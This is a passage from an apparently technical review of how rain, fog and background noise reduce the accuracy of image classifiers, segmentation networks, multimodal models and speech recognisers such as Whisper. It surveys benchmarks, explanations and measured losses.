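Fog hides textures such as fur and brick well before it hides an object's outline, so a network that depends on texture should fail in weather where people can still recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested part of this prediction by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on those pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also handled nearly all the distortions they tried, including noise and reduced contrast, better than a network trained on the original pictures, though it did worse with blur. None of the distortions was weather, but Ford and colleagues note that the same training brings moderate gains on all 15 synthetic corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark, which include fog, snow and frost.

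The repainted pictures may have exaggerated the role of texture, however. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting also covered the background with the second object's texture and often included pieces of that object's outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges. They removed local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, by cutting each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

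| | Accuracy kept without texture | Accuracy kept without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did, so it evidently relied more on small contours than on texture. The two accounts make similar predictions for weather, because fog fades small contours as well as surface detail. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came close to people on both tests. These figures don't show how the networks would do in fog. They may also overstate how well all the networks do, because the researchers selected mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence.

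Reliance on small features therefore seems a good explanation for the errors of older networks and a weaker one for those of recent networks. However, none of the twelve networks in the comparison has a design newer than 2023, and the 23 video models in GRAPE-Bench still lost almost nine points in rain. Something other than a preference for texture must cause at least part of that loss.

### Coarse and fine patterns

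Detail can also be described by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that make one side brighter than the other (low frequencies) to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with most of the frequencies removed. Pictures with only the highest frequencies look nearly blank to a person, but a network still reached more than 50% accuracy on them.

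That result shows that fine patterns contain enough information to learn from, but a network trained on ordinary pictures might not use them. Yin and colleagues therefore added one wave pattern at a time to ordinary pictures and counted the errors. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to every pattern except the broadest ones, which have the lowest frequencies. Training on pictures with random pixel noise sharply reduced the sensitivity to fine patterns but increased the sensitivity to the broadest ones.

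Pixel noise contains more fine patterns than natural pictures do, while fog mostly changes broad ones. Training with noise should therefore help against noise and hurt in fog. Ford and colleagues' Inception results fit this well. After such training, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on noisy pictures and fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy ones. The fall also shows a limit of the distance formula, because the training increased the typical distance to the nearest boundary, yet more foggy pictures ended up on the wrong side of one.

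Frequency alone doesn't fully explain why fog misleads a network, because training on noise with the same mix of frequencies can make the network worse in fog. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using random noise matched to the frequencies of their synthetic fog, which they called fog noise. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, and it fell in the thinnest fog as well. This is probably because fog adds a broad pattern but also reduces the contrast of whatever is in the picture, and the random noise doesn't reproduce that loss of contrast. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy statistical regularities that natural pictures share.

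Relying only on coarse patterns doesn't solve the weather problem for a network either. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) controlled which frequencies networks became sensitive to during training. Networks most sensitive to low frequencies, which carry coarse patterns, coped best with blur, but a network sensitive to a broad range did well on the weather corruptions. These experiments all used convolutional networks and none of them used rain, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to current models.

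### Averages from clear weather

Fog shifts the average brightness of a scene, and many networks contain layers that depend on such averages. Batch normalisation, a common type, takes an internal value $a$ and computes

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

During training, the layer calculates the mean and standard deviation from each group of pictures and keeps running averages of both. Once the network is in use, the layer applies those averages to every new picture. If the training pictures showed clear weather, it applies clear-weather averages even to a picture taken in fog.

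The car in the earlier fog example has a dark door (brightness 0.20) and a light panel (0.60). Suppose a layer normalizes brightness using a stored mean of 0.40 and a stored standard deviation of 0.20. (Real layers mostly work on the outputs of earlier detectors, but the arithmetic is the same.) In clear air, the door becomes −1 and the panel +1. Fog at 50 m raises their brightness to 0.58 and 0.73, so the layer now outputs +0.9 and +1.65. The next layer therefore receives a value for the dark door that is almost the same as the light panel's value in clear air. If the layer instead used the foggy scene's own mean and standard deviation, 0.65 and about 0.075, the door and the panel would return to roughly −1 and +1.

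This explanation is easy to test, because researchers can replace the stored figures and leave the rest of the network alone. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, recalculated the figures from small samples of corrupted pictures (32, for example) without retraining the network. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) made a similar correction to 25 network designs and improved the benchmark's error score for all of them, often by about 10 points. Since only the stored figures changed, the old ones must have caused the errors that disappeared.

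The old averages caused only part of the loss. Geirhos and colleagues measured 76.1% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on clean pictures. If Benz and colleagues' network was about as good, corruption lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the new averages recovered 9.5 of them, or roughly a quarter. That share covers all the corruptions in the benchmark and may be larger or smaller for fog alone. New averages can't recover all the loss, because they can rescale faint detail but can't restore detail that has vanished into the sensor noise.

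Many newer image models, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, use layer normalisation instead. It computes the mean and standard deviation from each input, so these models have no stored averages to go out of date. Stale averages are a well-tested cause of errors in older convolutional networks, many of which are still in use, but they can't explain why these newer models also fail in bad weather.

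### Backgrounds that stand in for the object

Boats usually appear on water and cars on roads. Training a model only to match pictures with labels doesn't teach it to separate the object from its surroundings if both help predict the label. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately flawed experiment from earlier work, in which the position of a single pixel in each picture of a handwritten digit indicated the correct label. Models trained on these pictures did poorly once the pixel was removed.

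Weather could quite easily mislead a model that relies on the background. Fog can hide the trees and buildings behind a van while the van stays clear, and snow can cover the road. If the model used those surroundings to recognize the van, its answer could change even though the van's pixels had hardly changed.

The evidence that networks rely on background colour is weak. When Yin and colleagues removed everything except the lowest frequencies, the pictures became blobs of colour, and a network trained on them still reached more than 30% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Some of those blobs must have been sky, grass or water, but others were the objects, and the network had nothing except blobs to learn from. Burgert and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary pictures and tested them on images that kept only colour information. Accuracy fell almost to zero. Those networks may have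 been able to use background colour, but they had learned to depend on other things.

Geirhos and colleagues' experiments also included 160 photographs of objects on plain white backgrounds. The researchers kept only photographs that four standard networks all labelled correctly. The networks can evidently sometimes recognise an object without any surroundings, but because of this selection, the set can't be used to measure how often a missing background causes an error. A direct test would put the same object, equally visible, in front of clear and foggy backgrounds. Without such a test, the background is a plausible cause of errors in bad weather, but a much less certain one than stale averages.

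### Likely words for unclear sounds

Many speech recognisers have an additional source of error because they use knowledge of language as well as sound. An encoder turns the recording into a series of internal values, and a decoder uses these to write the text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) describes Whisper's decoder as a language model guided by sound. When the sound provides little information, the decoder writes whatever text is likely.

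A simplified calculation shows how noise can change a speech recogniser's answer. Suppose a caller asks for "a table for fifty", and the words so far make "fifteen" ten times as likely as "fifty". In a quiet room, the sound matches "fifty" 100 times as well as "fifteen", so "fifty" is the more likely word overall, by 10 to 1. If traffic noise covers the end of the word, the sound might match "fifty" only three times as well, and "fifteen" becomes more likely, by 10 to 3. The same expectation would help a caller who really wanted a table for fifteen, because "fifteen" would be more likely by 30 to 1 despite the noise. Real decoders don't separate the evidence from the sound and the preceding words like this, but they have to balance the two in a similar way.

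The account predicts fluent errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys", spoken with an Indian accent, as "go and see what happens". The account also predicts that a decoder should invent text when there is no speech, because it has only its expectations to go on. Zolkepli found that Whisper often does this, and attributes part of the problem to training data. Speech collections usually contain only stretches where somebody is talking, so recognisers that learn from Whisper's transcripts of them get almost no examples whose correct transcript is empty.

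One version of Whisper, given further training that included non-speech sounds, produced words during silence much less often. But it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for an unmodified Whisper model. The extra training seems to have reduced the decoder's general tendency to output text, as would be expected if that tendency caused the invented sentences.

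A stronger language model doesn't necessarily make a recogniser worse in noise. Ginjala and colleagues compared nine recognisers, some of which use a large language model as the decoder. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the word error rate of the best of these, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, while the rate for Whisper's large version rose from 7.8% to 12.1%. They conclude that stronger language knowledge compensates better for noise. Their figures support this only weakly, because both rates rose by a little over half and Qwen already had most of its lead in quiet. The recognisers also differ in their training data and in how they process sound.

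Researchers disagree about whether larger speech models are more likely to invent words. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes more hallucination in larger models to their stronger expectations about language. Yet when Ginjala and colleagues silenced parts of their recordings, Whisper inserted 38 times as many words as recognisers with large language models as decoders. Among these recognisers, those that compressed the sound heavily before passing it on were more prone to repetitive loops. Zolkepli found that a Whisper version with four decoder layers instead of 32 wrote words over silence and music almost as often as the full version. How well the sound reaches the decoder may therefore matter as much as the decoder's size.

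Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, took two recognisers with encoders of 17 and 18 processing blocks and bypassed one block at a time. Bypassing a middle block made little difference, but bypassing the last one ruined almost every transcript. One recogniser, a CTC model that doesn't model how words follow one another, mostly produced garbled fragments. The other, which uses its previous output when choosing what to write next, got stuck in repetition. These transcripts were not the fluent text we would expect if a decoder without usable sound simply wrote likely sentences.

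An AI judge examined 354 outputs from these and related interventions and found no fluent invented text. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the connection to the sound is necessary for a hallucinated transcript but not sufficient. The second recogniser did occasionally invent text when left intact. On one damaged recording, it replaced a remark about birds that look like a dinosaur with one about a "diamond sword". Both recognisers are small, and Whisper's decoder, which learned from far more text, may behave differently when it loses that connection.

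The encoder, not just the decoder, can contribute to the guess. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that expectations from context already arise in the encoder and can override the evidence of the sound. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear test could detect signals related to hallucination in Whisper's encoder, most easily in the deeper layers. When they altered the encoder's internal values, Whisper invented much less text.

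*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compared recordings in which noise overlapped the speech with others in which it came before or after. Overlap made Whisper only slightly more likely to invent text, while the length and position of the non-speech sound had a clear effect. A long stretch of engine noise before someone speaks may be more likely to cause invented text than the same engine running under the words, even though the words are harder to hear in the second recording.

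Recent models that answer questions about sound have a related weakness. *VocalGrad* (2026) tested whether such models could tell if a property of a recording, such as its echo or background noise, had increased or decreased. On the echo questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered "increase" for 2.1% of the recordings and MiMo-Audio for 90.9%, so each model mostly repeated one answer. For background noise, a simple test could recover the correct answer from the models' internal values, but the part of each model that chooses the words made little use of it.

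## How much do rain and fog reduce the accuracy of image models?

Measured accuracy losses in fog and rain range from less than half a point to more than 40 points. The weather explains only part of that range, because studies also differ in how they produce the bad weather, which task they give the model, and which clear-weather score they use as a baseline.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which long served as the standard test of how well classifiers cope with ordinary corruptions. It contains 75 distorted versions of each picture used to test ImageNet classifiers, made by applying 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Three of the corruptions add random noise, four blur the picture, and four are digital effects such as compression. The paper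 classes the other four as weather. These are snow, frost, fog and a change in brightness.

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C do not include rain. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens, but they offered it as an extra for developers to use while building a model. Their fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which draws random cloudy patterns. Unlike fog that follows Koschmieder's law, it does not depend on distance, so a dog in the foreground can be as foggy as the hill behind it.

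Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network's errors with those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the percentage of pictures that a network labels wrongly at severity $s$. A network can get a low corruption error just by being accurate on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term:

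$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose AlexNet and a newer network had these error rates in fog (the figures are invented):

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 58% | 66% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 370 |
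| Newer network | 24% | 40% | 48% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 280 |

The newer network's corruption error is 280/370, or 76%. Its relative corruption error is (280 − 120)/(370 − 220), or 107%. It makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error rate by 32 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for AlexNet.

ResNet-50's real averages over all 15 corruptions were much like this, at 76.7% and 105.0%. For the three kinds of bad weather, Hendrycks and Dietterich report these corruption errors:

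| Network | Clean error rate | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 86 | 75 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 86 | 84 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 78 | 75 | 66 |

A score of 66 means that ResNet-50 made 66% as many errors in fog as AlexNet did, not that it mislabelled 66% of the foggy pictures. On clean pictures it made 55% as many, so its advantage over AlexNet shrank in fog, and shrank more in frost and snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better network designs had barely changed robustness itself, and that most of the improvement on corrupted pictures came from better accuracy in general. Some larger networks of the time were exceptions. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative corruption error of 80.1%, meaning that corruption raised its error rate clearly less than it raised AlexNet's.

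Scores have risen a lot since then. The ResNet-50 that Benz and colleagues tested got 39.2% of ImageNet-C right without any correction. In 2025, *LAION-C* compared 40 models that each got at least 60% right, choosing from the same 1,000 labels. Both figures are averages over all the corruptions, so they don't measure the effect of fog alone.

### Models that have already learned from foggy pictures

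The higher scores may not mean that newer models cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs had seen little fog or blur, so ImageNet-C tested them on something new. Many newer models are trained on web collections such as LAION, which holds hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. *LAION-C* argues that these collections already contain the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such models handle unfamiliar conditions.

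They give three pieces of evidence. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C, including its weather images. Models trained on web data also score close together near the top of a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new test vary widely. Finally, they calculated the FID, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of pictures are in a network's internal values. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new test.

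The search found such pictures in LAION but did not measure how much a model learns from them. The spread of scores is weaker evidence, because models can also score low when a distortion destroys information in the picture. To check whether the new distortions had done this, the researchers trained one large model further on more than 336,000 pictures with those distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on one distortion and from 24.6% to 67.4% on another, so the pictures must still have contained much information that the model had not been using.

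A camera's model may cope with fog because it learned from foggy photographs or because it can handle new conditions in general. The reason makes no difference to a driver in fog, but it matters in conditions that few people photograph and post online, such as wet snow stuck to half of a lens at dusk. A high score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a model can handle such conditions.

### People and models on the same pictures

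The new test uses six artificial distortions that seldom occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs. Another, called "glitched", shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours, and a third redraws everything as short vertical lines. The other three cover the picture with geometric shapes, cover it with small stickers cut from other photographs, or brighten and darken alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities. For every distortion and intensity, the test has 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which makes more than 130,000 pictures in total. The researchers set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess.

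For the human scores, 19 students sat in a darkened cabin, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for doing well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general models from OpenAI and Google that accept pictures and text.

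| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
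| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best person" average is the mean of the best score on each distortion, so it doesn't describe any single student. The top models beat it by about 12 points, mostly because they did better on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best people and the best models had similar scores on the other three distortions.

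The 16-category format comes from *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a comparison made when people were far better than networks at recognising degraded pictures. The two tests used different distortions, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because ResNet-50, a design from that earlier period, scored 19.9% on the new distortions while the average person scored 47.0%. The models must therefore have improved. Short viewing times don't explain the human scores either, since the students looked at each picture for over twelve times as long as the participants in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

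People and models still make mistakes on different pictures. The researchers measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce. If both are right half of the time, chance gives 50% agreement, and an actual agreement of 65% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.3. Most of the measured values lay between 0.15 and 0.45. A model with a person's average score can therefore still mislabel pictures that the person finds easy.

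The models may also be doing well in ways that would not help on the road. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers think some models identify it from the background that is still visible, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, relying on the background could fail in fog, which hides distant backgrounds first.

The test doesn't measure how much rain or fog reduces accuracy, because none of its six distortions imitates weather. The closest is the checkerboard, which imitates uneven lighting, and EVA-G handled it almost perfectly.

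### Recorded fog, rain and snow

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of image datasets for road safety, lists several made by adding fog or rain to clear Cityscapes photographs. It describes datasets designed specifically for bad weather as a more viable solution, such as ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which contains images of real bad weather.

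Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected the pictures for *ACDC* by driving around Switzerland with a GoPro camera. They drove in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with one condition per drive, and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They then drove the same route again in clear daylight. A program used the GPS readings to match each frame from the first drive with a clear one from about the same place.

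The collection has 1,000 pictures each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 taken at night. Annotators assigned a category to nearly every pixel. They first worked from the bad-weather picture alone and left unclear areas blank, then used the matching clear view and the original video to fill in what they could. Labeling took an average of 3.3 hours per picture. The labels therefore include some objects that a person could not identify from the bad-weather picture alone, and missing those objects is not necessarily a flaw in the model.

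The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score for each of 19 categories is its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels with that label in both the model's output and the answer key, divided by the number with that label in at least one of them. If the output and the key each have 100 car pixels, and 80 of these are the same, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The overall score is the average IoU across the categories.

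| Network and training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, clear Cityscapes | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepLabv3+, clear Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| HRNet, clear Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| HRNet, all four ACDC conditions | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes' own test pictures. The version trained on clear Cityscapes scenes scored 42 points lower than that in fog and about 36 points lower in rain. These are the largest losses for fog and rain in any study discussed here, but they overstate the effect of the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues labelled only the bad-weather pictures, not the clear views of the same streets, so the clear-weather score comes from different streets and a different camera. They also mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but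 in front of it at night and in clear weather.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much the weather contributes to the loss of accuracy. DeepLabv3+ scored 68.7% in fog after training on ACDC's foggy pictures, 23 points more than after training on clear Cityscapes scenes. Training on ACDC's night pictures, which contain no fog, raised its score in the same fog by almost 13 points, to 58.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require foggy training pictures. It probably came from training on pictures of Swiss roads taken with the GoPro, though night scenes may also have helped the network handle low contrast.

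After training on all four ACDC conditions, HRNet scored within 3 points of its Cityscapes result in rain and within 6 in fog. The scores come from different test pictures, but they suggest that even intense fog leaves most of the information a model needs. HRNet was the best of the four networks trained on ACDC pictures, but when trained only on clear weather, it did worse than the older RefineNet in every condition. Someone who chose a network by its clear-weather score could easily have picked the wrong one.

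Averages over categories also hide the errors that matter most on a road. The versions of DeepLabv3+ in this comparison had each learned from pictures of the condition they faced:

| Category | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93.8% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Person | 53.5% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Bicycle | 40.1% | 66.1% | 69.4% |
| All 19 categories | 68.7% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Fog lowered the overall score only slightly more than snow did, but the score for people was almost 25 points lower in fog than in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to size and distance, because a distant pedestrian occupies few pixels and fog removes most of the contrast from those pixels. The fog and snow images show different streets, so some of the gap may reflect where the pedestrians were.

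All these networks date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The video models in GRAPE-Bench lost far less accuracy in rain than HRNet did, but answering a question about a scene is a different task from labelling every pixel, and GRAPE-Bench compared clean and rainy versions of the same questions.

### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Adding fog to a photograph takes little effort and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so any loss in accuracy must come from the fog. Photographs taken in real weather are more realistic, but they differ in other ways too, as ACDC shows. Synthetic tests would have the advantages of both if models that do well in artificial fog also did well in real fog.

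In ACDC, training on synthetic fog gave no visible advantage in real fog, though the evidence is indirect. A network trained on the foggy version of Cityscapes from *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* scored 45.6% in ACDC's recorded fog, slightly less than the 46.4% that RefineNet achieved after training on clear pictures. A network also trained on recorded fog from Zurich reached 51.2%, but the extra points may have little to do with fog of either kind, because a network adapted to night driving reached 50.7% in the same conditions. The networks also differ in their training methods, which makes small gaps hard to interpret.

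Even two synthetic tests can be hard to compare, because the same severity number may stand for different amounts of distortion. Becker and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the clean and altered pictures at every level, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio and two other standard measures. When they did this for corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, the steps between levels were uneven, and for some corruptions the measured strength didn't rise steadily with each level.

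Becker and colleagues stress that the measured strength of a corruption is not the same as its difficulty for a model. For example, a thin, even fog changes the value of every pixel and so produces a poor signal-to-noise ratio, but every outline remains visible. A few drops on the lens can hide the only pedestrian in an image and still leave the ratio high.

Researchers can also adjust synthetic weather until it resembles real weather in photographs. Hasan and Peng (2026) did this in *CrowdCC* for programs that count the people in a crowd. They looked for simple statistics that separate crowd photographs with real rain or snow from clear ones, and chose contrast and saturation (how vivid the colours are) for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then set the light, moderate and high levels of synthetic weather so that each statistic fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles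 of its values in real weather.

This check rules out rain that is far too heavy or too faint, but it is limited, because a photograph of a dull, dry afternoon could have the same contrast and saturation as a rainy one. It also doesn't compare how models behave. Hasan and Peng call their benchmark a controlled stress test and warn that its ranking of models may not carry over to real images.

A researcher could use ACDC's paired views for a more direct test, by adding synthetic fog to the clear view of a street and comparing a model's output on that image with its output on the same street in real fog. The cars and pedestrians would differ between the two drives, so the comparison would work only for fixed things such as roads, buildings and signs. If several models ranked in the same order on both versions, there would be good reason to trust synthetic fog for choosing between them. Even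 then, the synthetic images might overstate or understate how much accuracy the models lose in real fog.

### Fog and rain in different tasks

Hasan and Peng tested 26 counting models on four collections of crowd photographs, applying 23 corruptions at three levels of severity each. They measured the average difference between the estimated and true number of people. Haze simulated with Koschmieder's law raised this error by 84% on average, so a model that was off by 60 people without haze would be off by about 110 with it. Only blurring the distant part of the picture (99%) and overexposure (86%) raised the error more. Their figures for environmental corruptions as a group imply that rain and snow raised it roughly half as much as haze did.

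Models that did badly in haze mostly did badly with lens flare too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.944, the highest for any pair of corruptions. Flare comes from stray light inside the camera, not from weather, but like haze it brightens the picture and reduces its contrast. The models are therefore probably sensitive to lost contrast in general rather than to haze in particular.

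Fog did almost no harm in another recent test. Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, examined models that find camouflaged animals, such as an insect on bark, and mark their outlines. The score is the Dice coefficient, $2|P \cap G|/(|P|+|G|)$, where $P$ is the area the model marks and $G$ is the animal's true area. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. These are the averages over five levels of severity:

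| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.567 | 0.523 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.539 | 0.530 |

SINet-v2's score fell by 0.4 points out of 100 in fog and by about 10 in rain. Sayem attributes the difference to how models find camouflaged animals. Such an animal has nearly the same colour as its surroundings, so a model has to rely on fine texture and edges. Fog dims these evenly, while rain streaks cut across them and add edges that don't belong to anything in the scene. Motion blur, which smears fine edges, lowered SINet-v2's score more than any of the other seven corruptions. Gaussian blur lowered ZoomNet's score the most, and random pixel noise lowered PFNet's the most.

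The simulated fog was also weak. Sayem's program blends every pixel with white, regardless of distance, by 12% at the mildest level and 44% at the most severe, so even the most severe level leaves 56% of the contrast. In real fog with a visibility of 150 m, an object about 29 m away would keep that much contrast, but a car 100 m away would keep only 14%. The result shows that these models tolerate thin, uniform fog, but not that fog in general does little harm.

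Fog reduced accuracy more than rain in recorded street scenes, the reverse of Sayem's result. All five networks that Sakaridis and colleagues had trained on clear Cityscapes pictures scored 4 to 11 points lower in ACDC's fog than in its rain. One possible reason is that street scenes contain many distant objects, which real fog obscures more than near ones. ACDC's rain might also differ from Sayem's, because drawn streaks are often sharper than the rain a camera records. A ranking of weather conditions by how much they reduce accuracy is unlikely to hold across tasks.

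Some recent results are more encouraging. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels the pixels of satellite and aerial pictures with categories a user types in. It averaged 57.3% IoU on clean pictures and 54.7% across six groups of corruptions. That average may hide a larger loss from any single corruption. The result also may not apply to road cameras, which look through a long stretch of fog along the road rather than down from above.

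### When a model answers in words

Rain raised the share of wrong answers from the multimodal models in GRAPE-Bench by almost a third. These models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A user can ask one whether the traffic light ahead is red, or ask for a description of a whole street.

An accuracy score doesn't show what kind of errors a model made. If a raindrop hides a traffic light, the model's answer might be that the light isn't visible or that it is green. A multiple-choice test may count both answers as errors, but only the first would prompt a driver or a control program to be careful.

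*LAION-C* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on distorted pictures, but the test can't show whether the models would have expressed doubt, because the instructions didn't allow it. The models were told that some pictures might be too distorted to recognise and that they should then give their best guess, always choosing exactly one of the 16 categories. GPT-4o chose wrongly for 57% of the mosaics, each time naming a definite category such as boat or snake. Both models date from 2024 and have long since been replaced.

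Multimodal models may invent details when visibility is poor. Whisper's decoder tends to produce likely words when the audio provides little information, and a multimodal model also generates its answer piece by piece, using the text so far as well as the picture. If someone asks what colour the traffic light is, "red" and "green" are likely continuations whether or not the light is visible. The speech results make such errors plausible for pictures but don't show how often they happen.

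A fair test would let the model answer "cannot tell" and count that separately from a wrong answer. It would also ask the model the same questions without a picture. If its answers for pictures with heavy rain closely matched its answers without a picture, the model would be relying on the wording of the question, even if some of those answers happened to be correct.

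## How often does background noise mislead speech models?

Background noise causes two kinds of error in speech recognition. It can mask spoken words, so that the recogniser writes other words or none. It can also lead to a hallucinated transcript when nobody has spoken. The word error rate (WER) measures only the first kind well, so a recogniser with a low WER in a noisy café may still transcribe an idling engine as words.

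### Error rates by noise level

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced the speech recogniser Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They compared it with other recognisers by adding white noise and pub noise to LibriSpeech, a public collection of people reading audiobooks. Many recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made fewer errors than Whisper when the noise was faint, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB. Once pub noise brought the SNR below 10 dB, they all made more errors than Whisper, so a comparison in a quiet room could have led someone to pick the wrong recogniser for a pub.

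Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SQuTR*, give figures for newer systems. They turned 37,317 written search queries in English and Chinese into speech with a voice generator, using the voice profiles of 200 people. They then mixed in 17 kinds of recorded noise, from buses and kitchens to restaurants. These are the word error rates for the English queries:

| Recogniser | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
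|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 10.3% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| Whisper small | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 8.8% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Fun-ASR-Nano | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
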